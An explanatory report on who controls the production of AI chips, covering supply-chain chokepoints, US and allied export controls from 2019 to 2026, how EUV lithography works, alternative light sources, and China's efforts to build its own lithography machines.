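# How long control of chipmaking could decide who builds AI hardware

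## The concentrated steps in making AI chips

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the main seller; Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, designs a rival line named Ascend. No single company or country makes such a chip alone. American firms design most of the leading ones, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory that sits beside the processor. Since 2019 the United States and a few allies have used their place in this chain to limit which chips and chipmaking machines reach China. China is trying to develop its own version of every step. Its state-led investment fund has put more than 686 billion yuan (about €87.5 billion) into the industry since 2014, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin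 institute that studies China. Whether the allies' position could last for decades is uncertain, partly because older chips would be enough for dangerous AI systems if those systems came to need less computing.

The position rests on chokepoints, which are steps in production that so few suppliers control that their refusal stops others from making the product. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Counting suppliers can mislead, however, and Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic,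 Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds the cost of switching, the stocks a buyer holds, how long a plant takes to approve a new supplier and how long that supplier takes to build capacity. Most of these factors are lengths of time, so it is useful to ask how long a chokepoint will hold.

### From design to data centre

Engineers first describe the chip in electronic design automation software, which simulates the circuit, checks it and turns it into a physical layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which has a German parent, dominate the market for this software. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the American share of this software and of reusable circuit designs at 68%, and of chip design at 51%. More companies design chips than make the software, and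 AMD, Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Huawei all have their own AI processors. Huawei has had difficulty getting its designs manufactured. It used other design firms as go-betweens to have Ascend chips made at TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for American legislators.

The finished layout goes to a mask shop, which writes each layer of the circuit onto a mask, a plate that works as a stencil for light. An advanced chip takes dozens of masks. The biggest chipmakers produce many of their own, and a few independent shops, mostly Japanese and American, supply the rest. Masks look like a weak chokepoint, although the machines that write the most detailed ones come mainly from two firms, one Austrian and one Japanese.

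A chip begins as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 cm across. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan lead the wafer market, with about three sizeable rivals in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Japanese firms are also prominent suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating applied to the wafer before each exposure. These materials cost little compared with the machines, but Marciniak points out that a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must be extremely pure and any replacement needs long testing.

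A fab, the plant that turns wafers into chips, then repeats a cycle for each layer of the chip. The cycle starts with lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a mask onto the photoresist. Lithography is the most concentrated step in the supply chain. ASML of the Netherlands is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light to print in one exposure details that older machines need several exposures to make. Two companies, ASML and Nikon of Japan, sell the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines, which shine 193 nm light through a layer of water.

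Other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit thin films, while inspection tools look for defects. The leading makers of this equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Each type of machine usually has two or three strong suppliers, and China has some of its own, such as AMEC. Producing a chip can take more than a thousand steps, and one type of machine cannot replace another, so a fab needs a complete line, with spare parts and service engineers. A country that built its own lithography machine would still need the other types.

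Very few companies run this cycle for outside customers at the leading edge. TSMC is far ahead in making AI processors. Samsung of South Korea is its established rival, Intel of the United States is trying to win more outside customers, and Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, is trying to enter the business. Ordinary chipmaking is spread much more widely. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, finds that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States hold nearly 90% of the world's wafer capacity, but that the ten largest manufacturers hold only about half. China has many fabs, but SMIC, its leading chipmaker, lacks the best machines for them.

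The processor still needs memory and packaging before it can be used. Three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. Advanced AI chips usually use TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, though ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, Samsung and China's JCET also offer packaging services, and China is a leader in the simpler kinds. Buyers have many more choices in the final steps, when contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the chips into servers and cloud companies install them in data centres.

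No single government controls all the concentrated steps. The United States is strong in design software and equipment but depends on Taiwan for fabrication. Taiwan depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which relies on specialised suppliers, some of them American. These countries share the leverage, and it lasts only while they act together.

### What a process node is

Chipmakers sell their manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, such as "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm". Decades ago the number matched a real dimension on the chip, roughly the length of a transistor's gate. Each new generation aimed to fit twice as many transistors into the same area, which requires shrinking lengths to about 0.7 times their previous size. Companies kept multiplying the number in the name by 0.7 even after it no longer matched the dimensions. On a typical 7 nm chip, the gates repeat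 at intervals of more than 50 nm and the finest wires at about 40 nm. Companies also choose their own names. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7", partly because rivals were using smaller numbers for comparable technology.

A node name therefore indicates a process's place in the sequence and its approximate density, but dates make a better comparison. TSMC introduced its 7 nm process in 2018, and SMIC's 7 nm phone chip for Huawei reached buyers in 2023. MERICS infers from this that SMIC was about five years behind. That estimate compares when each company's 7 nm technology first appeared and leaves out how many working chips each could make, and at what cost.

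### The export controls, 2019 to 2026

The first important restriction came through diplomacy. From June 2019 ASML was waiting for a Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to China, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The US government could not stop the sale directly. It could require its own licence only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and an American audit found that they did not exceed that threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. It therefore pressed the Dutch government, which let the existing licence lapse in about July 2019, according to van Gerven's *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*. In 2026 ASML denied having sold an EUV machine to China, Reuters reported.

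Later measures were mostly published rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, wrote the American ones.

- October 2022: the Bureau restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them for China as a whole, where earlier rules had mostly targeted named firms such as Huawei.
- July and September 2023: Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect, and the Netherlands began to require licences for some advanced machines, in the chronology of Caixin Global (2025).
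- October 2023: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits on chips. Nvidia had been selling China the A800 and H800, which it had slowed just enough to fall under the 2022 limits. The revision caught both.
- September 2024: the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older immersion DUV models, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains. The company had previously needed American licences for them.
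- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security added HBM and more equipment, and widened its claim over goods that foreign firms make with American technology.
- 2025: the Trump administration abandoned a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, that its predecessor had issued in January. In August it approved the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.
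- January 2026: Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for the more powerful Nvidia H200. Officials would now judge applications for China case by case, where before they had presumed refusal. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- May 2026: the Bureau confirmed that its licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
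- November 2026: a new rule required licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also tightened the checks that fabs must make on chip designers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further and bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

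The list mixes control over finished chips with control over the tools for making them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States blocked first the chips, then the tools, then the tools' components. Policy on finished chips has since swung back and forth, while the restrictions on lithography have tightened at each step above. The tools probably matter more for leverage over decades. A country that buys H200s gains computing power now but has to come back for the next model, whereas one that acquires a working production line can keep making chips after the sales stop.

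### Lag, share and threshold

Three measures describe how much leverage is left. Lag is the number of years a follower's chips trail the leader's. Share is the fraction of the world's new AI computing power that the follower makes for itself. Threshold is the amount of computing that is enough to train an AI system with a given level of danger. This amount depends on AI methods rather than chip policy.

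They are easy to confuse, so an invented case may help to separate them. Suppose there are two producers. The leader makes 32 units of AI computing this year and doubles its output every year. The follower's chips and output both stay exactly five years behind, so it makes 1 unit this year and also doubles its output every year. Each can put a year's output into a single training run, and training a dangerous system takes 64 units.

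| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Threshold, if fixed | Threshold, if it halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 6 | 2,048 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The follower reaches the fixed threshold in year 6, five years after the leader, even though the controls are a lasting success by two other measures: the lag never shrinks, and the follower's share never rises above 3%. Delaying the follower is not enough to keep it out for good. The controls would have to hold its output below 64 units permanently.

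Better training methods lower the threshold, which is the amount of computing a given capability needs, so the follower arrives sooner. If the threshold halves every year, the follower reaches it in year 3, only two and a half years after the leader. In general, when output doubles *g* times a year and the threshold halves *a* times a year, a follower *L* years behind arrives *L* × *g* / (*g* + *a*) years after the leader. This assumes that both sides have the same methods, which secrecy could prevent. Published estimates of the yearly reduction are higher than the twofold rate used here. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures from threefold to sixtyfold. At threefold, the follower in the example, who is five years behind, arrives just under two years after the leader.

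Lag and share can also diverge in other ways. A follower with one small modern plant might have no lag but a negligible share, while one with many old machines might have a large share despite a long lag.

### What depends on holding the supply

Several proposals for restraining AI assume that chip supply will stay controllable. In the plan Barnett analyses, states ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track production so that new chips go only to those centres. Tracking is feasible because a small number of fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips and a handful of companies supply those fabs. Barnett considers tracking new chips easier than finding those already sold, but classes a loss of tracking as difficult to reverse.

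Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would bar states without certified regulation of advanced AI from importing advanced chips. This threat would influence only states that cannot make good enough chips themselves. Barnett's plan could still work if China built a successful chip industry, provided that China had few new fabs and let inspectors in. It is hard to see what Belfield's agreement would offer China in that case.

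Chipmaking also has to stay concentrated long enough for devices that monitor chips to be developed and widely installed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews devices that would let inspectors check how chips are used. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. The total is five and a half to eight years, and Ansari expects chipmaking to stay sufficiently concentrated for about that long.

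Others worry that a few countries could control the supply of AI chips for decades and might then be able to decide who has advanced AI at all. Marciniak sees a division already forming between countries that can develop or host advanced AI and countries that import it, and argues that control of the bottlenecks gives states and companies power that does not come from military strength. But Marciniak expects restrictions to lead to stockpiling, substitution and parallel industries over time, and a permanent monopoly would require all of those to fail.

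The hope for a restraint agreement and the fear of a monopoly both assume lasting control of chipmaking, but the agreement needs more complete control. It breaks down if one producer outside it passes the threshold, and the follower in the example does so with 3% of the world's new computing. A monopolist could lose that 3% and still control nearly all the rest.

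## How lithography machines work and why they are hard to replace

A lithography machine works like a slide projector that shrinks its picture, projecting the mask's pattern onto the photoresist at a quarter of its size. This makes masks easier to produce, because any flaws shrink too. According to Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light*, one exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, about the size of a large coin. The machine therefore shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure about 90 times to fill it. A developer liquid then washes away the exposed resist, and the remaining resist serves as a stencil for etching.

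### How fine a pattern light can print

A short formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines, or roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the shapes on the mask and the angle of the illumination. ASML gives 0.25 as the lowest physically possible value of k₁. A row of lines splits light into beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The optics need at least two of these beams to recreate the lines, and at 0.25 two beams only just fit, at opposite edges of that cone.

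| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV, the newest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

The move from immersion machines to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14 but the half-pitch by a factor of only 3.5, because EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light. The width of this cone is measured by the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 for optics that work in air or a vacuum. Immersion machines exceed that limit by using a layer of water.

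### Multipatterning

The finest wires on a 7 nm chip are spaced 40 nm apart, a half-pitch of 20 nm, which is too fine for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. A fab without EUV therefore uses multipatterning, which builds up one layer in several passes.

The simplest method divides the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure then needs a half-pitch of only 40 nm, which an immersion machine reaches at a k₁ of 0.28. Another method gets two lines from each printed one. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away except on the ridges' sides. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin lines in place of each one. A second round turns the two lines into four, but the fab needs further exposures to cut the lines to length.

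These methods work commercially. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion machines alone. The methods are also expensive. A layer that takes four exposures uses a lithography machine four times and needs extra etching and coating on other machines, so a fab of a given size makes fewer wafers. Alignment errors also grow. If the second mask lands 3 nm to one side, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and wires on either side of the narrow gaps may leak current or touch. Each added pass is another chance to spoil the chip, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

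One EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of patterning at 7 nm, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*, and making 5 nm chips without EUV might take up to a hundred steps. A country without EUV can therefore still make 7 nm chips, but at a higher cost and in smaller numbers, and these disadvantages grow steeply with each denser generation.

### The path of light through an EUV machine

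The machine makes its light from molten tin. A generator shoots 50,000 tin droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, each about 30 micrometres across and travelling at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, which gives the main pulse a larger target. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser built by the German company Trumpf, heats the tin to over 200,000 °C, according to *FELs and the Future of Lithography* by Black, Nguyen and colleagues. The heat strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom and leaves a plasma, a gas of charged particles, that emits light at 13.5 nm and many other wavelengths.

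A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers this light and sends it into the rest of the machine. Because the collector faces the exploding tin, the source pumps in 600 litres of hydrogen a minute to keep debris off it. Some tin still reaches it, so fabs have to replace collectors regularly, which Black and colleagues estimate costs millions of dollars a year.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light travels through a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, thin enough that their faint reflections reinforce one another and together return about 70% of the light. The surface has to be almost perfectly smooth. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if a mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. The German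 optics company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier for some of these mirrors.

The first mirrors shape the light into a narrow strip and direct it at the mask, which is also a mirror, with the circuit drawn in a material that absorbs EUV light. Further mirrors shrink the reflected pattern fourfold and focus it on the wafer. Because the strip is narrower than the area to be printed, the mask and the wafer both sweep through it during the exposure. They ride on separate stages, and the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer to match the reduction. An error of a few nanometres between the stages would misalign the new layer with those below.

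### Why light is scarce and what it costs

After ten reflections at 70% each, 2.8% of the light remains (0.7¹⁰). The real figure is lower because other parts of the machine also block light. *Accelerator-based lithography and the Induction Storage Ring Light Source* (Ehrlichman, 2026), a survey by a physicist at the American accelerator laboratory SLAC, puts it at about 1%. Black and colleagues estimate that a source needs about 1 MW of electricity to deliver 500 W of usable EUV light. At 1%, 5 W of that light reaches the wafer, or 1/200,000 of the electrical power used.

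Slightly worse mirrors let through much less light because the losses multiply. Ten mirrors that each reflect 65% of the light pass 1.3% of it, less than half as much as ten that reflect 70%. An imitator with the 65% mirrors would need a light source about twice as powerful to print at the same speed.

The resist needs a fixed dose of energy, so a machine with half the light has to expose each field for twice as long. Cutting the dose saves time but causes errors. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so a given dose contains far fewer photons, and chance variation in where they land can leave lines ragged or broken.

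The power of the light source determines whether an EUV machine is economical, as a rough calculation shows. ASML's breakthrough was a 250 W source that allowed 125 wafers an hour, according to the company's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). A machine typically spends 60% of its time exposing wafers, according to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017), so each wafer takes about 17 seconds of exposure and 12 seconds of handling. If the machine costs €180 million, which is within heise online's range, and runs three-quarters of the time for five years, each pass of a wafer through it costs about €44. A Chinese start-up showed a prototype 15 W source in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. At that power, each pass would take five minutes and cost about €460. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that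 TSMC's 3 nm process needs 20 to 25 EUV exposures per wafer, so the cost of lithography machines alone would rise from about €1,000 a wafer to about €10,000.

Stoppages matter just as much, since a machine that runs half as many hours costs twice as much per wafer. A government might pay these prices for chips it could not get otherwise, but it would still need ten weak machines, each with its own set of mirrors, to match the output of one strong one.

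ASML also keeps improving the machines a rival would have to match. In February 2026 it demonstrated a 1,000 W EUV light source, which fires three laser pulses at each of 100,000 droplets a second (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). According to Particle.news' *ASML Validates 1,000‑W EUV Light Source*, ASML expects the source to raise output from about 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030, and sees a way to reach 1,500 W.

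### How ASML got there

Few people believed in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at first. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early EUV images in 1986 to an audience that doubted them. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that reviewers of a Bell Laboratories proposal that year said chips would never need details as small as 100 nm. Government laboratories in the United States pursued the idea anyway, and Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992.

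In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid the national laboratories to develop the research for industrial use. ASML started its own programme the same year and joined the American effort in 1999. It shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and in Albany, New York, and in 2008 the Albany machine produced the first test chips with full-sized exposures. Samsung released the first product with chips made by EUV, the Galaxy Note10 phone, in 2019, eleven years later. Jos Benschop, who set up ASML's programme, had predicted volume production by 2006.

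Zeiss solved the optics problem, which everyone had feared, fairly early. The light source took longer. Cymer, a company in San Diego, had early success with tin droplets and then struggled for years to reach 250 W, while ASML's customers complained publicly about missed targets. ASML bought Cymer in 2013. After the first machines arrived, chipmakers also needed time to adapt their masks, resists and design software. Benschop estimates that this took one or two process nodes.

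In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the future buyers of the lithography machines ASML was developing, took stakes in the company and agreed to help pay for its research for five years. This funding let ASML continue while the machines were still losing money, and the three companies had a reason to keep testing them in their fabs.

ASML's suppliers make most of each EUV machine. VerWey counts about 5,000 suppliers and 100,000 parts, and cites a report that ASML builds only 15% of the machine itself. ASML owns Cymer, a key supplier, and 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to the AI Futures Project. A newcomer would have to recreate the work of these companies as well as ASML's.

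Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that had led the lithography market, both built experimental EUV machines and then gave up on EUV. The AI Futures Project thinks they failed to turn a working machine into one that was profitable for both its maker and its buyers. The small number of buyers probably made this harder. In 2022 ASML built only about 40 EUV machines, for a handful of chipmakers, and the three largest had already invested in ASML. A second supplier would have had to spend as much on development for a fraction of the sales. Nikon kept selling immersion machines, and Canon turned to nanoimprint lithography.

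China has a prototype that produces EUV light but has not produced working chips. The AI Futures Project uses ASML's dates to forecast when China could have its own EUV machines.

### Accelerator light sources

Several groups want to replace the exploding tin with a particle accelerator. In a free-electron laser, the accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets whose poles alternate. The magnets shake the electrons from side to side, and the shaken electrons emit light. The light in turn sorts the electrons into clumps one wavelength apart, which then radiate in step. When they do, the power rises with the square of the number of electrons. The wavelength is

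λ = λᵤ / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where λᵤ is the spacing of the magnets, γ is the electrons' energy divided by their energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. With magnets that repeat every 3 cm and a K of 1, electrons of about 660 million electronvolts emit at 13.5 nm. More energetic electrons would give a shorter wavelength, which tin cannot do.

The idea of using free-electron lasers for lithography is as old as EUV LLC, but cost was an obstacle. Ehrlichman estimates that an ordinary free-electron laser would be about 80 metres long, deliver less than 400 W and cost more than $500 million for each lithography machine it served.

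xLight, a Californian start-up, plans to spread the cost over many machines. Its accelerator would recover most of the energy left in the used electrons and supply 2 kW of light to each of 16 lithography machines. By the company's figures, that is four times the light of a 500 W tin source for half the electricity. The US government finalised a $150 million award in June 2026 for a prototype in Albany, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026), and xLight aims to expose wafers with it on an ASML machine in 2028. It was also in talks that month to raise another $350 million, as Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reported.

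ASML studied free-electron lasers and dropped them, and in September 2026 it again rejected accelerator-based light sources in favour of its 1,000 W tin source, according to *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026). Musk has publicly backed the technology for Terafab, a chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan in Texas, but the plant is due to receive an ordinary ASML machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*.

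Reliability would be the main test in a fab, because a failed accelerator would stop every machine that shared it, whereas a failed tin source stops only one. An accelerator that runs 99% of the time, as one that IBM used for lithography research did, would leave 16 machines without light for 88 hours a year. xLight therefore proposes two accelerators for each fab, which would both be down for less than an hour a year if their faults were unrelated. The light must also be steady. Tin sources hold the dose to well within 1%, while free-electron lasers can be unstable. xLight would have to match that precision for months while mirrors carried the light across a building. Even if xLight fully succeeded, buyers would still depend on ASML for the rest of the machine.

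Tsinghua University in Beijing is working on steady-state microbunching, in which electrons circle in a ring and a laser keeps them in clumps short enough to radiate in step on every lap. A ring could in principle emit light continuously. Researchers proposed the method in 2010 and are still testing the principle on a ring in Berlin, with Chinese participation. Dense clumps fall apart, so each can hold only a little charge, and an ordinary ring therefore produces little power. The Tsinghua group has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing. Before a fab could use the method, the group would have to demonstrate hundreds of watts at 13.5 nm for weeks at a time. China would then still lack the mirrors, stages and masks, though a strong source could make up for poor mirrors. With mirrors that reflect 65% of the light, a 1,000 W source would deliver about as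 much light to the wafer as a 480 W source with mirrors that reflect 70%.

### X-rays, stamps and electron beams

Substrate, an American start-up, wants to replace ASML's entire machine with its own X-ray lithography system, which also uses a particle accelerator. The company says it has printed 12 nm features and contact holes 30 nm apart, and that it could cut the cost of an advanced wafer from about $100,000 to under $10,000 by 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *US startup Substrate raises 100M to take on ASML and TSMC*. That resolution would rival that of current EUV machines. In October 2025 Substrate's chief executive, James Proud, hoped to have machines in production in an American fab within a "couple of years", The Edge Singapore reported. A week later the chip-equipment analyst Hutcheson (2025) pointed out in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* that the company had no product for sale.

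X-ray lithography has failed before. IBM and NTT worked on it in the 1980s and 1990s, using a mask held just above the wafer with no optics in between. The image was the same size as the mask, so every flaw printed at full size, and neither company could make good enough masks. Substrate has not disclosed enough to tell whether it avoids this problem. A few sharp images are little evidence that its process would work in production. To show that, the company would have to print complete layers aligned with the ones beneath, count the defects over thousands of wafers, and do it fast enough to be economical for a fab.

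Nanoimprint machines press a patterned template into liquid resist, harden the resist with ultraviolet light and lift the template off, instead of projecting the pattern with light. Canon put such a machine on sale in 2023, claiming lines as fine as 14 nm, and delivered one to a research institute in Texas the following year. The machine is much simpler than an EUV scanner and uses far less power. But the template touches the wafer, so a speck of dust can damage the template and leave the same defect in every later print. The template's features must also be as small as those it prints, as with the old X-ray masks. Memory chips tolerate some defects because they contain spare cells, so they are a likelier first use than processors. Before nanoimprint could be used for AI chips, Canon would have to show that templates survive thousands of impressions and line up with earlier layers to within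 a few nanometres.

Electron beams already draw finer lines than EUV, and they need no mask. The city government of Hangzhou in China has announced a machine called Xizhi that it says can draw lines 8 nm wide, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts*. Chinese media presented it as a way round the export controls. But it is slow, because the beam draws the pattern point by point. With a beam of 100 nanoamperes and a resist that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, both plausible values, a pattern covering a quarter of a 30 cm wafer would take about two days per layer. To compete in a fab, an electron-beam machine would have to write dozens of wafers an hour. Mapper, a Dutch company, tried to speed up writing by using thousands of beams in parallel, but it went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML bought its patents. At two days a layer, a hundred single-beam machines could complete the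 finest layers of about two 3 nm wafers a day. That is enough for research, and CSIS expects Xizhi to be useful there and in making masks.

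## China's own lithography machines and the forecasts for them

China can buy some immersion DUV machines under licence but no EUV machines, so it is trying to build both. For most of the past two decades it relied on one company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which took a state contract in 2002 to develop a 193 nm machine. SMEE fell well short, so the government renewed the effort in 2008.

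Few fabs have wanted SMEE's machines since then, according to the AI Futures Project. The only one that has sold steadily uses 365 nm light, which is two generations behind 193 nm. SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm machine in the early 2010s, then discontinued it. It built a prototype 193 nm machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold hardly any. Most buyers used SMEE's machines for packaging, which needs much less precision than the front end, where a fab forms the transistors. In 2025 SMEE moved the packaging business into a new company, AMIES, and concentrated on front-end machines.

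Fabs had good reason to avoid SMEE's machines. An executive at a Chinese equipment company, interviewed for Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, described a client whose SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in the plant. A faulty machine can ruin wafers that have already been through hundreds of steps, so a fab that could buy from ASML gained nothing by trying SMEE. But a lithography company finds many faults only when a fab runs its machines on real wafers, so SMEE's machines stayed poor partly because it had few customers.

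Rumours of a 28 nm immersion machine from SMEE have circulated for years. A shareholder announced one online in December 2023, but the post soon disappeared. At the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026, SMEE said customers were in the final stage of validating such a machine, according to a Chinese post cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* also reports that SMEE staff said its lithography systems were in mass production. That statement could equally describe its older models.

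### Huawei as coordinator

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020 and began to support Chinese equipment makers. SiCarrier, a toolmaker founded in Shenzhen in 2021, reportedly employs many former Huawei engineers. The AI Futures Project describes it as a Huawei spin-out, but Huawei denies any affiliation. SiCarrier's Shanghai affiliate, Yuliangsheng, develops lithography machines with staff and technical help from SMEE. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion DUV machine by September 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025).

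*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who told the Financial Times that Huawei has a "project management role" in the DUV effort. Huawei invests in suppliers and persuades fabs to try their products, which SMEE never managed on its own. Huawei's venture arm, Habo, has invested in RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources, and Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics.

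The optics are still a weak point. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly use projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have been bought second-hand. That could be enough for a few prototypes, but a company that wants to build a hundred machines a year cannot depend on second-hand lenses.

Other companies in the industry are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, according to American Affairs, and SMIC has come under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs on machines that were never meant for them. Some Chinese executives worry instead that the work is too scattered. In a recent article in a Chinese science journal, leading academics and the heads of several chip companies called for a single national effort to create a Chinese ASML.

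### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

The government's EUV project was secret until December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype, finished early that year, in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by then. The Chinese team tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machines, which are about as big as a school bus. It then built a much larger machine to get more power, which fills nearly a whole factory floor.

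The team included recently retired engineers from ASML, who worked under false names. People close to the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. Some came from old ASML machines and others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand dealers, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the buyer's identity. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera over each desk records their work.

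A state optics institute in Changchun worked out how to feed the EUV light into the machine's optical system, which made the prototype operational. The prototype's optics are still much worse than those Zeiss makes for ASML, and the team cannot simply buy better ones.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, according to Reuters, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) instead gives 2028 as the intended start of mass production, a far more ambitious goal.

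Since then there has been little news and no report of a working chip. Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month Langdao Silex, the Shanghai start-up with the 15 W light source, said that 90% of the source's components were Chinese and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) explains that the main obstacles are power and long-term stability.

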